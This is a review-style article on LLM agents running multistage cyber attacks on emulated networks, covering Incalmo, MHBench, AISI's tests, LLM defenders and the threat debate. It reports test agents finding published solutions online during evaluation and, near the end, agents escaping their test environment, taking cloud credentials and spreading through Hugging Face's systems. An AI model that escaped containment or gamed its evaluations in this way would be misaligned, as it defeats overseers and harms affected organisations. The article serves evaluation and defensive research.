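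The restriction to known vulnerabilities is easier to defend. The authors point out that real red teams and intruders often chain known techniques together, as the Equifax attackers did. The study's results therefore apply to companies that are slow to patch.

Anthropic noted that the researchers had tailored some tools to the test scenarios. This may apply less to the November 2025 version of Incalmo, which can also use Metasploit, a large public library of exploits. Metasploit should make Incalmo more general, but the paper gives no separate scores for attacks that used it.

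Singer and colleagues call the emulated networks their "best effort", because companies keep the details of their networks secret. They suggest testing Incalmo on real company networks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an outside group, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, ran their own attacker on MHBench and found its scenarios less complex than enterprise or military networks, so they added commercial training networks. The *AEGIS* researchers also wanted a network closer to a real company's. They used one with 41 computers, 37 of them running Windows, with a remote-access gateway and Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts across an organisation.

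The last objection is that models may have seen the answers in training. The authors reply that earlier systems failed on MHBench, which suggests the models hadn't seen such problems. This is only weak evidence, since a model can fail on material it has seen. For later models, they propose keeping some future networks secret.

An agent with internet access can also look up answers during a test. On one commercial training network, an agent in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' study found published solutions online and then reached 19 of 27 flags, the hidden tokens that prove a machine has been compromised. The researchers accepted only 14 of those 19.

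### Do models still need Incalmo?

Anthropic adopted the group's networks for its own testing, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on them. CyberScoop reported that Sonnet 4.5 "consistently outperformed" Sonnet 4 on those networks but still had "a critical gap" when it had to run an attack mostly by itself.

In a follow-up, Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with the older Sonnet 3.5 on the Equifax copy, giving each a command line and standard penetration-testing tools. Sonnet 3.5 searched its own attack machine for passwords, concluded that the environment was too restricted, and stopped without scanning the target network. Sonnet 4.5 identified the vulnerable web application within about two minutes, recalled its flaw, and wrote a working exploit from memory. It then used the web server to reach the databases.

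The newer model could do on its own what Incalmo's task agents had done for Sonnet 3.5. Sonnet 3.5 could already direct the attack when Incalmo handled the details, and Anthropic takes this as evidence that the older model could reason strategically but lacked technical knowledge. That fits the Carnegie Mellon group's original diagnosis.

But Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only two of five trials on this network, and without Incalmo it made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks that Anthropic tested. It is also unclear how much data it usually stole. Anthropic announced that the model could take all the simulated personal data, but the published comparison lists "2+ database files" for the run it describes. Schneier (2026) quotes the announcement at length in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*.

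Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, on eight MHBench scenarios with up to 30 hosts. They used a modified version of CAI, an open-source framework that runs an LLM with ordinary attack tools. CAI was one of the systems that failed in the Carnegie Mellon study. In one run there, with Sonnet 4, it found the web servers, tried three unrelated exploits and stopped. With Opus 4.6, the modified version captured 67 of 164 flags in one-hour sessions. It took every flag in four small and medium scenarios, 20 of 30 in a larger office network, 8 of 25 in a star-shaped one, and apparently none in the other two.

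In that study, better models seem to have mattered more than better teamwork among agents. On the commercial network with 27 flags, Opus 4.6 captured 14 whether it worked alone or with other agents, while the best run with the previous model, Opus 4.5, captured 8. The comparison is rough because technical faults cut short 8 of the 10 Opus 4.5 runs.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on its own network, The Last Ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the network has about 20 hosts in four subnetworks, and the model starts without credentials. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed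 an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the gap between the two models could easily be due to chance. The newer Mythos also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card, also reports that outside testers found Mythos Preview to be the first model to solve one of their private networks from start to finish.

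The boldest claim came in July 2026 from Cato Networks, a cybersecurity firm. Palmer (2026), in *Single Prompt Enables ChatGPT to Execute Full Cyber-Attack Chain*, reports that GPT-5.5 gained administrator control of a test network in about 40 minutes from one prompt. The network used Active Directory and imitated a typical company's. Before this single-prompt run, Cato had run six scenarios, and it used their combined lessons to make the attack faster. Cato kept the prompts secret, and Palmer gives no success rate. Cato warned against treating the results as representative of all companies.

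| Model and tester | Network | Tools | Defenders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic | Equifax copy, 50 hosts | Command line, standard attack tools | None | Success in 2 of 5 trials |
| Opus 4.6, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues | Eight MHBench scenarios, up to 30 hosts | CAI, standard attack tools | None | 67 of 164 flags |
| Mythos Preview (newer version), AISI | The Last Ones, about 20 hosts | Up to 100 million tokens of text; no special attack layer mentioned | None | Finished in 6 of 10 attempts |
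| GPT-5.5, AISI | The Last Ones, about 20 hosts | As above | None | Finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5, Cato, as reported by Palmer | Active Directory test network | Autonomous agent; prompts secret | Not described | Administrator control in about 40 minutes |

The finding that unaided models mostly fail at multistage attacks was sound for early 2025 models, but it no longer holds for the best ones. AISI's results date from spring 2026, so the newest models can probably do at least as well.

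The broader claim that tooling matters has held up better, though mostly for weaker models. Sonnet 4.5 still needed Incalmo on more than half of the networks. Cato's Guy Waizel told Palmer that the real capability appears when a model has orchestration and well-tested tools around it. But none of these tests compared Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 with and without Incalmo, so it is unclear how much such a layer would help them. It might make the strongest models cheaper to run and more reliable, even if they can finish an attack without it.

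Models with freely downloadable weights, which made no progress in the group's 2025 tests, have improved too. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) measures whether agents can install software that keeps their access to captured machines, which was one of the agents' weak points in the 2025 study. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each installed such software on at least one target in 67.7% of 65 multi-host tasks, with three attempts per task. However, coordination across several hosts "remains limited", and agents that did well on one network layout could do worse on another.

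*RangeFactory* (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Kimi-K3, on 287 attack chains, each placed in four network settings. The models all had the same attack tools and up to 300 turns and one hour per run. Adding machines around the target lowered success only moderately, but the models spent much more effort exploring irrelevant hosts. Such wasted exploration was one of the main problems in the Carnegie Mellon study, and it now seems to slow models down more often than it stops them.

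### What happens when someone defends the network?

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also added LLM defenders to two of the MHBench networks, with Opus 4.6 as the attacker. This is close to the experiment Singer and colleagues left for future work, although the attacker used CAI rather than Incalmo.

A single defender on one important machine did little to stop the attacker. On a small, six-host version of the Equifax network, it protected one web server, so the attacker used the same flaw in the other web server and still took four of the six flags. On the 30-host office network, the attacker took between 18 and 21 flags depending on where the defender was placed, compared with 20 when there was no defender.

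When the researchers put a defender on every machine, or gave one defender administrator access to all of them, the attacker took nothing on either network. With Opus 4.6 defending, the single defender also cost less, at $2.81 on the small network and $1.31 on the large one.

On the office network, the defenders won by blocking traffic by default, "rendering every server unreachable". A real company needs customers to reach its web servers, so this result does not show that the problem is solved. The MHBench scores are based on flags, time and cost, and include no penalty for a defender that takes the business offline.

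Results on the commercial networks were mixed. The defender had a 30-minute head start, the network plans and every administrator password. In a military scenario with about 15 hosts, the defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes, blocked it 16 minutes later, and lost no machines. The same attacker had captured the whole network when nobody defended it.

In a company scenario, the defender lost because it changed the account passwords but left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in there, read the defender's password changes in the logs, and took over the domain. The defense still slowed the attack from about 4 hours to 12 and cut the number of captured hosts from 11 to 6. A smaller defender model, alias2-mini, locked itself out in the fourth hour and saved none of the 11 hosts.

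The paper's headline result, that defenders reduced attacker success to between 0% and 55%, leaves out the single defenders on MHBench and the failed alias2-mini run. Most of the authors work at Alias Robotics, which developed both alias2-mini and CAI, so they have a stake in the idea of small AI defenders.

Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026), in *BlueSTAR*, give more weight to the disruption a clumsy defense can cause, and include it in their scoring. Their system responds to familiar threats with fixed rules and uses an LLM when the evidence is ambiguous or builds up over time. They tested it against seven attack chains on two live networks with industrial equipment. In an attack whose signs were too faint for a fixed threshold, the rules alone lost all five protected assets, while the combined system saved all five. When an intruder kept returning with a stolen credential, the rules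 kept ending the session, while the LLM moved to restrict the credential.

The LLM couldn't do this from raw security logs. Even the best model fell behind the incoming data by a factor of 3.7, and only 3.8% of its detections were correct, so the system first condenses the logs into a short list of warning signs. The attackers in these tests could retry and switch methods when something failed, but they didn't study the defender and adapt their strategy to it. An attacker like the one that read the defender's logs in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* might do better.

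### How serious is the threat?

Many security professionals think that AI mostly speeds up attacks that defenders already know how to stop. Campus Technology's *Research Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026), a roundup of industry research, found that stolen credentials, phishing, misconfigurations and exposed services were still central risks. Identity or privilege problems featured in 75% of completed investigations. The company attack in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* is consistent with this view, because in the undefended version it succeeded entirely through default or reused passwords and legitimate administrative tools.

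In CyberScoop's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026), Matt Hartman, a former US cybersecurity official, argues that companies can monitor agents and limit what they may do, with some loss of speed and capability. The article also describes a dispute over an essay in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could build a network of hijacked computers capable of "taking over the entire internet". Ciaran Martin, who used to run the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei hadn't explained how the agents would break in, persist or escape law enforcement. Sekar's reported view of such warnings seems closer to Martin's.

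Schneier, a well-known security writer, is more worried about the near term and expects automatic exploitation to be "a major change in cybersecurity". AI agents have also now carried out at least one multistage attack on a real company without anyone ordering it, which is much harder to dismiss than a result from an undefended replica. Boboila and colleagues describe how agents under evaluation escaped their test environment in July 2026, obtained cloud credentials and spread over a weekend through the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

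The two camps recommend much the same precautions, such as prompt patching, access controls and monitoring. They differ more on whether organisations can apply them in time. Boboila and colleagues cite figures showing that intruders take an average of 29 minutes to move from the first captured machine to a second, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. Anthropic expects attackers to start using newly disclosed flaws within hours, rather than months. The change would be smaller for some companies, since someone found Equifax's flaw just two days after it was disclosed.
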